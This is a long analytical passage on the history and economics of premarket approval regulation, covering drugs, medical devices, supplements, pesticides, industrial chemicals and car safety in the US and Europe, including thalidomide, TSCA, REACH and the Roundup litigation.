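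The US Congress (1938) required the maker of a new drug to file its safety investigations and the drug's full composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The government had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or if it lacked the information to judge whether the drug was safe. If the government did not act, the application still took effect after 60 days, but officials could postpone that date to as much as 180 days after filing.

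### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 as one of about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, some of them half-time. A month later her supervisors gave her an application from the American firm William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a newcomer. A German company had been selling the drug since 1957, and Canada and 20 other countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years*.

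All three reviewers of the file found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey found that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The FDA told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and did so again after the company resubmitted it. Staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of each review because a drug would be approved by default if its file was forgotten, which Kelsey understood had happened once.

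In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time, and she demanded more proof of safety. Merrell's representative had known of the letter but had not mentioned it until she asked. Later that year, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell eventually withdrew its application.

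Contrary to legend, Kelsey did not discover the birth defects. Hooper and Henderson, in an article for the Cato Institute (2024), point out that Merrell did not know about them when it applied and that the FDA learned of them when the public did. But Kelsey's refusal to accept weak evidence kept the drug off the market long enough for better evidence to arrive. That evidence came from European families, so the United States benefited because other countries had approved the drug first.

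*US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that thalidomide caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Although the FDA had not approved the drug, around 20,000 American patients had taken it in loosely supervised trials, because the 1938 law let companies send experimental drugs to doctors without first showing the FDA any evidence of safety.

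Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for changes to drug law since before the disaster, partly to control prices, but with little success. After the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress unanimously passed a revised bill without the price controls.

The US *Drug Amendments of 1962* made three large changes. First, no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed that deadline, the drug stayed off the market. Second, a company had to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug worked, which meant "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Third, the law authorised the FDA to demand animal tests before a company tried a drug on people, and required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

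In a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson object that thalidomide was an effective sedative. Its problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered. They are right that the disaster gave no particular reason to demand proof of effectiveness. That idea came from Kefauver's campaign against expensive drugs that did little for patients. But the new rules on trials did address a gap that thalidomide had exposed. The 1938 disaster had added approval to a bill that lacked it, whereas much of what passed in 1962 had already been proposed but didn't have enough votes before thalidomide.

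The law treated older drugs less generously than Huber's theory would suggest. Congress deemed existing applications approved, but government contractors still re-examined the effectiveness of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, as Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) describes. According to the FDA, thousands of prescription products left the market or had their labels changed in the years after 1962.

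European governments also moved towards approval. Britain set up a voluntary review committee in 1963 and passed a licensing law in 1968. Under a 1965 directive, members of the European Economic Community had to require authorisation before sale. West Germany, where thalidomide did the most damage, did not pass a full approval law until 1976. Countries with quite different politics adopted approval, which supports the disaster theory, but West Germany's delay shows that the size of a disaster does not determine how quickly a legislature acts.

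### Why approval worked for drugs

A drug is easy to identify because the application for approval states what it contains and how the company makes it. Officials can therefore check whether the pills in a pharmacy match the ones researchers tested. The drug is also the same for every patient, so results from a few thousand people help predict its effects on the next million, though trials can miss a rare side effect.

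Controlled trials solved a different problem, which is that many patients recover without treatment. Suppose 60 of 100 people sleep better after taking a new pill. Their doctors could write glowing reports like those in Merrell's file. But if 55 of 100 similar people sleep better after taking a dummy pill, the drug has helped only about five. When Cavers was writing, researchers had no well-established way to make this comparison. The British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, became the model for assigning patients to treatments at random. By 1962 Congress could require such evidence by law.

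Doctors and pharmacists made the rule easier to enforce. A company can earn little from a prescription drug it may not promote to doctors, so it has a strong reason to apply for approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the agency should not have approved.

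### What approval cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient had not been sold before. About 42 a year went on sale in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the drug market to estimate that there would have been roughly 41 a year after 1962 without the law. He therefore attributed nearly all of the fall to the law.

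Peltzman then looked for a benefit. If the old system had let through many useless drugs, doctors would have tried them and then stopped prescribing them, and sales of new drugs would have held up better after 1962. He found little sign of this. Counting the lost drugs, he concluded that the law had hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

Critics had good reasons to doubt the size of this estimate. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and counting them treats a minor variation on an old sedative as equal to a breakthrough. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, compared the United States with Britain, which had looser controls. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something besides the American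 law was therefore making drugs harder to discover, though the law probably made the American decline steeper.

Peltzman's method is also little help in predicting how companies would behave without the FDA. A 1977 article published by the Cato Institute offers some evidence. Drug companies selling in Latin America, where markets were relatively free, generally made broader claims for their products and gave less information about hazards than they did in the United States.

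Later research focused on delay. People who die waiting for a drug are usually invisible in politics, as Huber argued, but AIDS patients organised. In October 1988 they and their supporters besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from companies in return for meeting deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the deadlines as 12 months for a standard review and six for a priority one.

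Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that faster reviews under this system saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. The two results are compatible, since faster reviews can save many lives overall even if rushed decisions at the deadline lead to some deaths.

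The FDA has recently reduced the evidence it requires. In April 2025 it announced that it would phase out compulsory animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of protein drugs, in favour of computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. That November its leaders described how treatments tailored to a patient's genetic mutation could be approved on results from only a handful of people. In February 2026 they announced that the agency would normally require one controlled trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials.

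The move from two trials to one makes a useless drug more likely to pass. Under the usual statistical test, such a drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in a single trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. Supporting evidence can make up some of the difference, depending on its strength. Congress had allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and a second trial can take years and cost many millions of dollars. In all these cases, the company still needs the agency's consent before it sells the drug.

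### Devices and supplements

In 1971, when medical devices did not need approval, A.H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the uterus. More than two million American women used it. Its string could draw bacteria into the uterus, and some women suffered severe infections, infertility or death. Robins stopped American sales in 1974. So many women sued that the company filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and its reorganisation plan set aside nearly $2.5 billion for them. Most of the compensation came more than a decade after the injuries.

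Congress responded in 1976 by sorting devices according to risk. Simple products such as bandages faced general rules, riskier ones had to meet standards, and the most dangerous needed premarket approval. However, a maker could avoid full approval by showing that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in 1976. The FDA later accepted comparisons with devices that had been cleared this way, so a new product could differ considerably from the 1976 device at the start of the chain.

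This exception became the normal route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent to earlier ones and gave full approval to 32, according to figures the Supreme Court quoted in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The agency spent about 1,200 hours on each application for full approval and about 20 on each clearance by similarity. The difference is partly sensible, because engineers improve devices in small steps and a full trial for each new version would be wasteful. But similarity to an old device proves little if nobody ever tested the old one.

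Dietary supplements suggest that the nature of a product doesn't fully determine whether it needs approval. They often come as pills, people take them for their health, and researchers could test them as they test drugs. In the early 1990s the FDA proposed stricter rules, and supplement makers encouraged their customers to protest to Congress. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let companies keep selling supplements without approval. Ingredients already on sale could stay on the market, while companies had to notify the FDA 75 days before selling most new ones. To remove a supplement, the agency had to prove that it was unsafe.

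Ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, showed how this burden of proof worked in practice. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 after reports of heart attacks and strokes, but did not ban it until 2004, the year after the death of a professional baseball player who had taken it. Huber's theory explains this treatment of supplements well, since millions of people already used them.

### Suing over an approved product

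Approval gives drug makers and device makers different protection from lawsuits. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had passed full premarket approval, and the 1976 law barred states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that a jury verdict against the design would amount to such a requirement, so Riegel's claims failed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let patients sue over a device that was cleared only because it was similar to an existing one, since the FDA had not reviewed its safety in the same way. A device maker that goes through the harder review therefore gets more protection.

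Congress never wrote a similar clause for prescription drugs. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a musician, Diana Levine, who developed gangrene and lost her forearm after a clinician injected the nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved its warning label, but the Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. FDA rules allowed the company to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and the majority saw no sign that the agency would have rejected a stronger one. They also observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits could reveal unknown dangers.

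In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked claims against generic drug makers over inadequate warnings, because these makers must use the same label as the original brand and cannot strengthen it on their own. A patient's ability to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand or the generic, even though both contain the same drug.

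## Pesticides and industrial chemicals

Pesticides also need a government agency's approval before sale, but in the United States no single disaster like the elixir deaths led to that rule. Congress set up the system to protect farmers from bad products and later used it to protect health and wildlife. In 1976, Congress passed a much weaker law for most other industrial chemicals, including some that are just as poisonous.

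### A law against bad insecticide

In 1910 the most common insecticides were arsenic compounds. Some brands were too weak to kill insects, and others were strong enough to ruin the crop. *Pesticide Problems, Part I* (Hockenberry, Endres and Coppess, 2026) found that growers, entomologists and manufacturers all supported the Insecticide Act of 1910, which set standards of purity and honest labelling. The manufacturers wanted to protect their market's reputation and avoid differing state laws. When congressmen asked at a hearing whether the sprays might harm birds, the bill's chief advocate dismissed the idea, and the committee returned to discussing whether the products worked.

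New synthetic chemicals such as DDT came into wide use after the Second World War. Under the 1910 law, officials often learned of a bad product only after it had done serious damage. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) of 1947 therefore required makers to register every pesticide with the Department of Agriculture. Congress also widened the definition of a "misbranded" product to include some that injured people or other vertebrates when used as directed.

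The Secretary of Agriculture could not at first refuse to register a pesticide, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), so registration was not yet premarket approval. If the department objected, the maker could register the product "under protest" and sell it anyway. In 1964, Congress authorised the department to refuse to register unsafe or ineffective products and to remove them from the market, according to the EPA's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) Enforcement*.

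By then, food law had introduced a stricter test. The 1938 food and drug law let the FDA limit pesticide residues, but only after a public hearing and detailed findings, and the agency managed to set only one limit in 15 years. In 1952 a House committee reported that DDT was building up in the tissues of the general population. The committee knew of no deaths from it, but agreed with public health experts that prevention should not have to wait for "impressive statistics from the death records". Two years later, Congress required makers to show the FDA that any residue left on crops would be safe before they could register the pesticide. The first serious safety test before sale therefore protected people who ate the crops, but not yet farm workers or wildlife.

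### *Silent Spring* and the end of DDT

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson described how long-lasting pesticides spread from fields through soil, water and the food chain, killing birds and fish far from where anyone had sprayed. President Kennedy's science advisers raised similar concerns in a report the next year. Carson told a Senate subcommittee that chemicals had legitimate uses, but that the law did not adequately protect people from poisons their neighbours applied.

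Lawsuits could do little about the harm from DDT. Nobody owns wild birds, so nobody could claim damages for their deaths. People with DDT in their bodies could not tell which farm or factory it had come from, and usually had no illness to sue over.

The Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists and lawyers, sued to make the government cancel DDT's registrations. In January 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that officials had to start cancellation proceedings whenever there was a substantial question about a pesticide's safety. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just taken over pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture. After seven months of hearings, the examiner recommended keeping the remaining essential uses of DDT. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's head, overruled the examiner in June 1972 and cancelled nearly all of them, with exceptions for public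 health. American use of DDT had already fallen from almost 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million, partly because insects had become resistant.

Ruckelshaus cancelled most uses of DDT four months before Congress passed a new pesticide law, so he had to rely on the old rule against misbranding, which was originally meant to protect farmers buying insecticide. Under that rule, a pesticide was misbranded if no directions on its label could make it safe, even if its maker was honest. The rule could therefore be used to protect falcons and pelicans as well.

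The 1972 law made the new purpose explicit by requiring the EPA to conclude, before registering a pesticide, that it will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment. The Cry Wolf Project's *Environmental Pesticide Control Act (FEPCA) of 1972* quotes the agency as saying the law shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

### How registration works now

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide sends the EPA its formula, its test results, any evidence of harm and a proposed label. The agency then decides whether the risks are reasonable, given the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of the pesticide's use. A pesticide that poses some danger can therefore pass if it is valuable enough to farmers. This counts as approval regulation because the maker has to run tests and the agency can reject the pesticide based on the results.

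A pesticide's label matters more than most product labels because it is illegal to use the pesticide in a way that conflicts with it. After approval, the maker must report new evidence of harm, and the EPA must review each registration every 15 years. The agency can cancel a registration, or suspend it immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

The EPA no longer has to check whether a pesticide works, which was Congress's concern in 1910. In 1978 Congress let the agency waive evidence of effectiveness so that staff could concentrate on safety. For many products, a farmer who buys a useless spray now has to rely on the market or a lawsuit.

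The 1972 law let older pesticides stay on sale until the EPA had reviewed them under the new test. Congress expected the reviews to take a few years, but the EPA did not finish them until 2008.

### Ninety days' notice for everything else

In 1971 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised the president, reported that a growing number of metals and synthetic chemicals were entering the environment. Researchers had mostly tested them for immediate poisoning and knew little about slower effects such as genetic damage. The government could then require tests before sale only for pesticides, drugs and food additives, according to an EPA history, *The Toxic Substances Control Act*.

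The council drafted a bill that would have made companies notify the EPA 90 days before producing a new chemical, and let the agency require tests before production began. President Nixon had the testing power removed before the bill went to Congress. In 1972 the Senate passed a version that required the EPA's express approval of every new chemical, while the House passed a much weaker one with the chemical industry's support. The two chambers took years to agree on a bill.

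Dozens of workers at a converted petrol station in Hopewell, Virginia, developed severe nervous disorders from making an insecticide called Kepone. The governor closed the James River to fishing, and *60 Minutes* covered the story. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976, and President Ford signed it hours before it would have lapsed. TSCA does not cover pesticides, however, so the Kepone case fits poorly with the theory that disasters determine the form of the law.

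The final law kept the 90-day notice. A company had to hand over what it already knew about a new chemical but did not have to run any tests. If the EPA thought the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, it could restrict or ban production while it waited for more information. If the company objected, the agency had to ask a federal court for an injunction. If the EPA took no action by the deadline, the company could start production.

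The EPA's history calls TSCA a "weaker notification statute" than the drug law. In the years before 1995, the agency reviewed almost 2,300 new chemicals a year, or about nine every working day, often with little or no data on their effects. A company could avoid learning that a chemical was harmful by not testing it, but the EPA sometimes assumed the worst about untested chemicals and restricted them more than necessary.

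Chemicals already on the market were regulated even more lightly. The EPA compiled an inventory of existing substances, and companies could keep making anything on it without notifying the agency. By the mid-1990s the inventory listed more than 70,000 chemicals, including new ones added after review. *Toxic Substances Control Act (1976)* explains that the EPA had to show that tests on an existing chemical were warranted before it could require them. The agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could order testing.

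### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos should have been easy to regulate. Researchers had known for decades that its fibres cause lung disease and cancer, and Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, had filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because so many victims were suing. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA used TSCA to ban almost all products containing asbestos.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) required the agency to use the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the EPA had not properly considered options between doing nothing and a ban. The judges also objected to the cost, reckoning that banning three of the products would cost $200–300m and save about seven lives over 13 years.

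The court had a point about those three products. But under its reading of the law, the EPA had to assess the costs and benefits of a series of alternatives before it could ban anything. The agency could not ban asbestos after a decade of preparation, so it had little hope of banning chemicals whose dangers were less well known. It did not attempt another ban of this kind until Congress changed the law.

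### What grandfathering does

Huber warned that exempting old products can keep safer ones off the market. Suppose a company sells a solvent that makes ten people ill each year, and could switch to a new one that would make only two ill and earn the company an extra $1m. If the law requires $1.5m of tests for new chemicals only, switching would lose the company $0.5m, so it keeps selling the old solvent and eight more people fall ill every year. If both solvents need the same tests, the company has to spend $1.5m either way and is better off switching.

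Before 2007, European law required tests on new chemicals in quantities as small as 10 kilograms a year, but exempted about 100,000 chemicals that were on the market by 1981. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) did not require tests for new chemicals, so it discouraged them less. Its larger drawback was that nobody had to find out what effects the old chemicals had.

The European Union ended most of this exemption with a regulation called REACH, which took effect in 2007. Under its "no data, no market" rule, any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more tests. Existing chemicals had to meet the same requirement in stages, with the last deadline in 2018.

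REACH still does not require approval for most chemicals. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each registration is complete, but examines only some of them closely. Only certain highly dangerous substances need permission for each use. REACH thus imposes the compulsory testing of an approval system on thousands of chemicals, but gives regulators a veto over only a small number.

In 2016 the United States amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require an EPA decision on a new chemical's risk before a company can produce it. Previously, a company could go ahead if the EPA did not act. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) attributes the reform partly to long-standing concerns that the EPA could not get enough information about dangerous chemicals or adequately control them. The agency can now order tests more easily, and it no longer has to show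 that a restriction is the least burdensome one. It must also review existing chemicals, starting with those of greatest concern. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

New industrial chemicals in America therefore now need a form of premarket approval, but applicants still don't have to run a standard set of tests. The main chemical industry association supported the reform, partly because states had begun restricting chemicals on their own. Manufacturers had supported the 1910 insecticide law for much the same reason.

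### Why pesticides got the stricter law

People knew that pesticides were poisonous decades before anyone had to prove them safe. The sprays of 1910 contained arsenic, but Congress was concerned only with whether they worked. Pesticides are designed to kill, so the companies selling them expect them to be toxic, whereas most industrial chemicals are dangerous only by accident. That difference does not by itself explain why the two are regulated differently.

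The connection to food is a better explanation. In 1971, the three groups of chemicals that needed testing were pesticides, food additives and drugs, all of which people swallow. Lawmakers had already accepted that the government should check what people eat, so they could extend food law to pesticide residues. People also absorb industrial chemicals through air, water and household goods, but the route is harder to see and the maker can more easily blame something else.

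Shavell's theory assigns delayed harm to regulation because victims can seldom trace it. This helps to explain why Congress acted on both pesticides and industrial chemicals. The 1952 committee and the 1971 council both argued for acting before there were known deaths, which is a different kind of pressure from public anger over dead children. But both kinds of chemical can do delayed harm, so this does not explain why their laws differed.

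The number of substances explains more. If tests had cost an average of $1m for each of the 2,300 new chemicals a year, the total would have been $2.3bn a year, and many of those chemicals would never have earned $1m. Even before 1962, there were only a few dozen drugs with new active ingredients a year. However, REACH suggests that testing can be compulsory even for large numbers of chemicals, as long as the requirements rise with the quantity produced.

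Industry's political strength and timing both mattered. Pesticide makers had accepted registration in 1947, when it was little more than a check on labels. By the time environmentalists became powerful, the system already existed, and the argument in 1972 was over what the EPA should look for. Other chemicals had no such system, and their makers fought over whether to create one, winning important concessions from Nixon and the House.

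Hockenberry and colleagues argue that pesticide law has protected manufacturers from the start. Their evidence is strong for 1910 but weaker for later years, because manufacturers then lost the market for DDT and had to pay for much more testing. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a separate opinion in *Durnell* that smaller rivals cannot afford the required studies. This does not show that the large companies asked for the law.

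### Suing over a registered pesticide

In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas farmers said that a weedkiller called Strongarm had damaged their peanut crops. The label recommended it wherever peanuts grew, although it could stunt them in alkaline soil. Dow argued that FIFRA blocked the lawsuits because states may not add to federal labelling requirements. The Supreme Court held that a state may enforce a duty equivalent to the federal rule against misbranding. It also noted that the EPA did not judge whether a product worked when it approved the label. The farmers could therefore pursue claims about the same problem that the 1910 law had addressed.

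The weedkiller Roundup, which Monsanto began selling in 1974, raised the harder question of what happens when the EPA has considered a danger and decided that no warning is needed. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, as probably carcinogenic. The EPA has repeatedly reached the opposite conclusion since 1991, as have regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union. But a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's 2020 health assessment because the agency had not adequately supported its conclusion about cancer.

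About a dozen juries found that Roundup had caused the plaintiff's cancer, although Monsanto won other trials. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11bn by July 2026, and roughly 69,000 lawsuits were still pending.

John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, after using Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years. He sued, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25m because the label carried no cancer warning. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June 2026. The majority reasoned that Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved and could not add a cancer warning without permission, so a state could not punish the company for leaving one out.

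Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented with Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that under FIFRA, registration is no defence to a charge of misbranding. The EPA had once fined Monsanto over an approved Roundup label that failed to warn that the product could leak onto the user. This shows that the agency can approve an inadequate label. The majority answered that if new dangers emerge, the EPA can require a new warning and anyone can petition it to do so. That protects future users if the agency acts, but it does not compensate anyone who is already ill.

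After the decision, plaintiffs can still bring claims against pesticide makers that do not depend on the label, such as that the product's design was defective, and a state can still ban a pesticide altogether. But failure to warn had been the most successful claim in the Roundup cases. *Bayer gewinnt Glyphosat-Prozess* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that in October 2026 another Missouri jury found unanimously for Bayer, the German company that now owns Monsanto.

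On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25bn over two decades. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on the person's exposure, age and illness, according to Lieb's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (2026). Earlier settlements bring the total to about $18bn. Bayer bought Monsanto for $63bn in 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *Bayer's $7.25B Roundup Settlement Gets Initial OK From Judge* (2026).

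Because of these sums, Bayer took glyphosate out of the Roundup it sells to American households and considered withdrawing the weedkiller from farms, although the EPA had not asked for any change. If the regulators are right that glyphosate does not cause cancer, the lawsuits penalised a useful product, but if the juries are right, victims had to wait decades for compensation and the approved label did not mention the risk.

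The settlement also tries to address future illness by covering people who used Roundup before 17 February 2026 and are diagnosed within 16 years of final approval, according to The Packer's *Bayer Proposes Class Settlement Deal in Monsanto's Roundup Litigation*. In spring 2026, a federal judge overseeing thousands of other Roundup cases questioned whether a Missouri court could bind people elsewhere who do not yet know they will get cancer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has 'Grave Concerns' About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026). Opponents of the settlement can still appeal.

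## Cars: self-certification in America, type approval in Europe

American and European governments both require approval before a weedkiller can be sold, but only the Europeans require it for cars. A company must get an authority to approve a new model's design before selling it in Munich. To sell the same model in Chicago, the company itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. A crash does the same damage in either city, so something other than the technology must explain the difference.

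### Fifty years of lawsuits

Early American car law dealt mainly with drivers. States licensed them and registered their vehicles but did not approve designs. The Federal Highway Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* describes the beliefs behind this arrangement, which lasted into the 1960s: that road safety was the states' business, that people could learn to drive safely, and that the industry should set its own rules. Anyone hurt by a badly made car had to sue for compensation.

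At first even that was difficult, because a manufacturer usually owed a duty of care only to its immediate customer, and most motorists bought from dealers. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and had not tested it. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Cardozo (1916) held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care because it knew that a badly made car would injure people, and that people other than the dealer would drive it without testing it. Cardozo objected that Buick's argument would limit its duty to the dealer, the one person who almost certainly would not use the car.

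The dissenting judge objected that Buick had bought 80,000 wheels from the same supplier without a known failure, but Cardozo required only "ordinary and simple tests" of the parts. His rule suited defects that made a car worse than its maker intended. Suing over a design shared by every car of the model was much harder, especially if the design had worsened the injuries without causing the crash.

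In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a man had died because his car's frame lacked protective rails along its sides. The court reasoned that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if the maker could foresee them. It said that any requirement to make cars safe to crash in would have to come from legislatures.

Another appeals court disagreed two years later. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Gibson (1968) called collisions "statistically inevitable" and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that causes injury or death. He concluded that General Motors (GM) had to take reasonable care to limit the harm from the "second collision",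 in which the driver hits the inside of the car. Gibson allowed Larsen to take his claim to trial, without deciding whether the Corvair was defective.

Other courts gradually followed *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* overruled it in 1977. For half a century after *MacPherson*, courts had often excluded liability for the harm that better design could most easily have reduced, and such liability became common only after Congress had started to regulate cars. On Shavell's theory, however, car crashes should have been well suited to liability, because the victims know when they have been hurt and by which car, and the makers can afford to pay.

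### The 1966 Safety Act

About 50,000 people died on American roads in 1965. Johnson (1966) said in *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* that over the Labor Day weekend, 614 Americans had died on the highways and 29 had died fighting in Vietnam.

Safety campaigns had long blamed drivers, "the nut behind the wheel". By the late 1950s a few researchers and officials were asking what injured people in a crash. The causes included steering columns, hard dashboards and doors that flew open, all of which engineers knew how to improve. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, recounts that Ford had advertised a car with extra safety features in 1956. When it sold poorly, the industry concluded that safety did not attract buyers.

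The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which singled out GM's Corvair. He told a Senate subcommittee that even a careless driver deserved a "second line of defense", and that building cars that protected people in a crash was more realistic than expecting everyone to drive perfectly. GM had hired private detectives to look for damaging information about him. After they followed him into a Senate office building, the company's president had to apologise at a televised hearing. The Senate passed the safety bill 76–0 and the House 317–0.

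Cars had killed people a few at a time for decades before this law, and no single crash prompted it. The scandal that helped the bill pass was about the detectives. This fits the theory that scattered deaths are less likely than a visible catastrophe to produce an approval requirement, although it also shows that Congress can act without one.

The industry's main alternative was to regulate itself. Time reported in 1966 that a Ford vice-president had proposed a board of four car company presidents and an outside chairman. President Johnson had originally asked for a law that would allow the government to set standards, but senators wanted one that required it to, and the final law did.

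Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government had to issue its first safety standards by 31 January 1967, based on existing ones. The maker had to label each car to certify that it complied. Selling a car that did not comply could bring a fine of $1,000, with a maximum of $400,000 for a related series of violations. A company that discovered a safety defect had to notify owners, but the Act did not yet require free repairs.

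Congress expressly provided that a carmaker who met the federal standards could still be liable under common law. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag because the federal standard had deliberately given makers a choice of safety devices. Still, a carmaker gets less protection from meeting a standard than a medical device maker gets from full approval.

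Huber's theory explains the choice of standards well. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), he contrasted cars, which must meet standards, with aircraft, which need certification before they carry passengers. By 1966 one in six Americans worked in making, supplying or servicing cars, according to a Senate report, and American companies sold about nine million cars a year. Requiring approval would have delayed the next year's models until the government had set up an agency to approve them.

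Today NHTSA buys new cars from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, as NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* explains. If a car fails, engineers investigate and may press the company for a recall. Because the agency buys from dealers, the company cannot build a special car for the test. But customers may already be driving thousands of the same model when the agency finds a problem.

### From rules to recalls

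Congress wanted the new agency to write rules that would force companies to develop safer technology, and gave it power over recalls almost as an afterthought. Within twenty years the agency was putting recalls ahead of rules. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) attributes this to a legal culture in which courts and politicians distrusted general rules but readily accepted action against a particular faulty car.

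NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Carmakers could challenge a rule before anyone had tried to comply with it, and judges wanted evidence that the technology worked on real roads. But the agency was trying to require devices that few cars had yet, so it could not get that evidence without the rule. The rules it lost included demanding ones on antilock brakes and on airbags and other "passive" restraints, which protect people without any action on their part.

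The burden of proof that Huber described worked against NHTSA here. A court will strike down a standard if the evidence for it is weak, so old designs stayed on the market when NHTSA lacked evidence against them. An agency that screens new products can defend a refusal by saying that it doesn't know whether they are safe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market because it lacked evidence that the drug was safe.

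Congress pushed the agency in the same direction as the courts. One ruling had left in place the part of the restraint rule that let companies fit an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. Supporters thought the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring interlocks and limited seat-belt buzzers to eight seconds. The same law strengthened recalls by making companies repair defects for free.

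The courts also made recalls easy to justify. If more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, NHTSA did not have to show why they failed or that anyone had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80.

Recalls address the cause of only a small share of crashes. A 2008 survey for Congress attributed 130 of 5,471 crashes (2.4%) to the condition of the vehicle, and poor maintenance caused some of those. A better seat belt or a stronger door can protect people in the other crashes too. Recalls probably do some good, since one econometric study that Mashaw and Harfst cite estimated that recalling a model cuts its accidents by about 10% on average. But Mashaw and Harfst found no solid evidence that the total benefit of recalls comes close to the cost.

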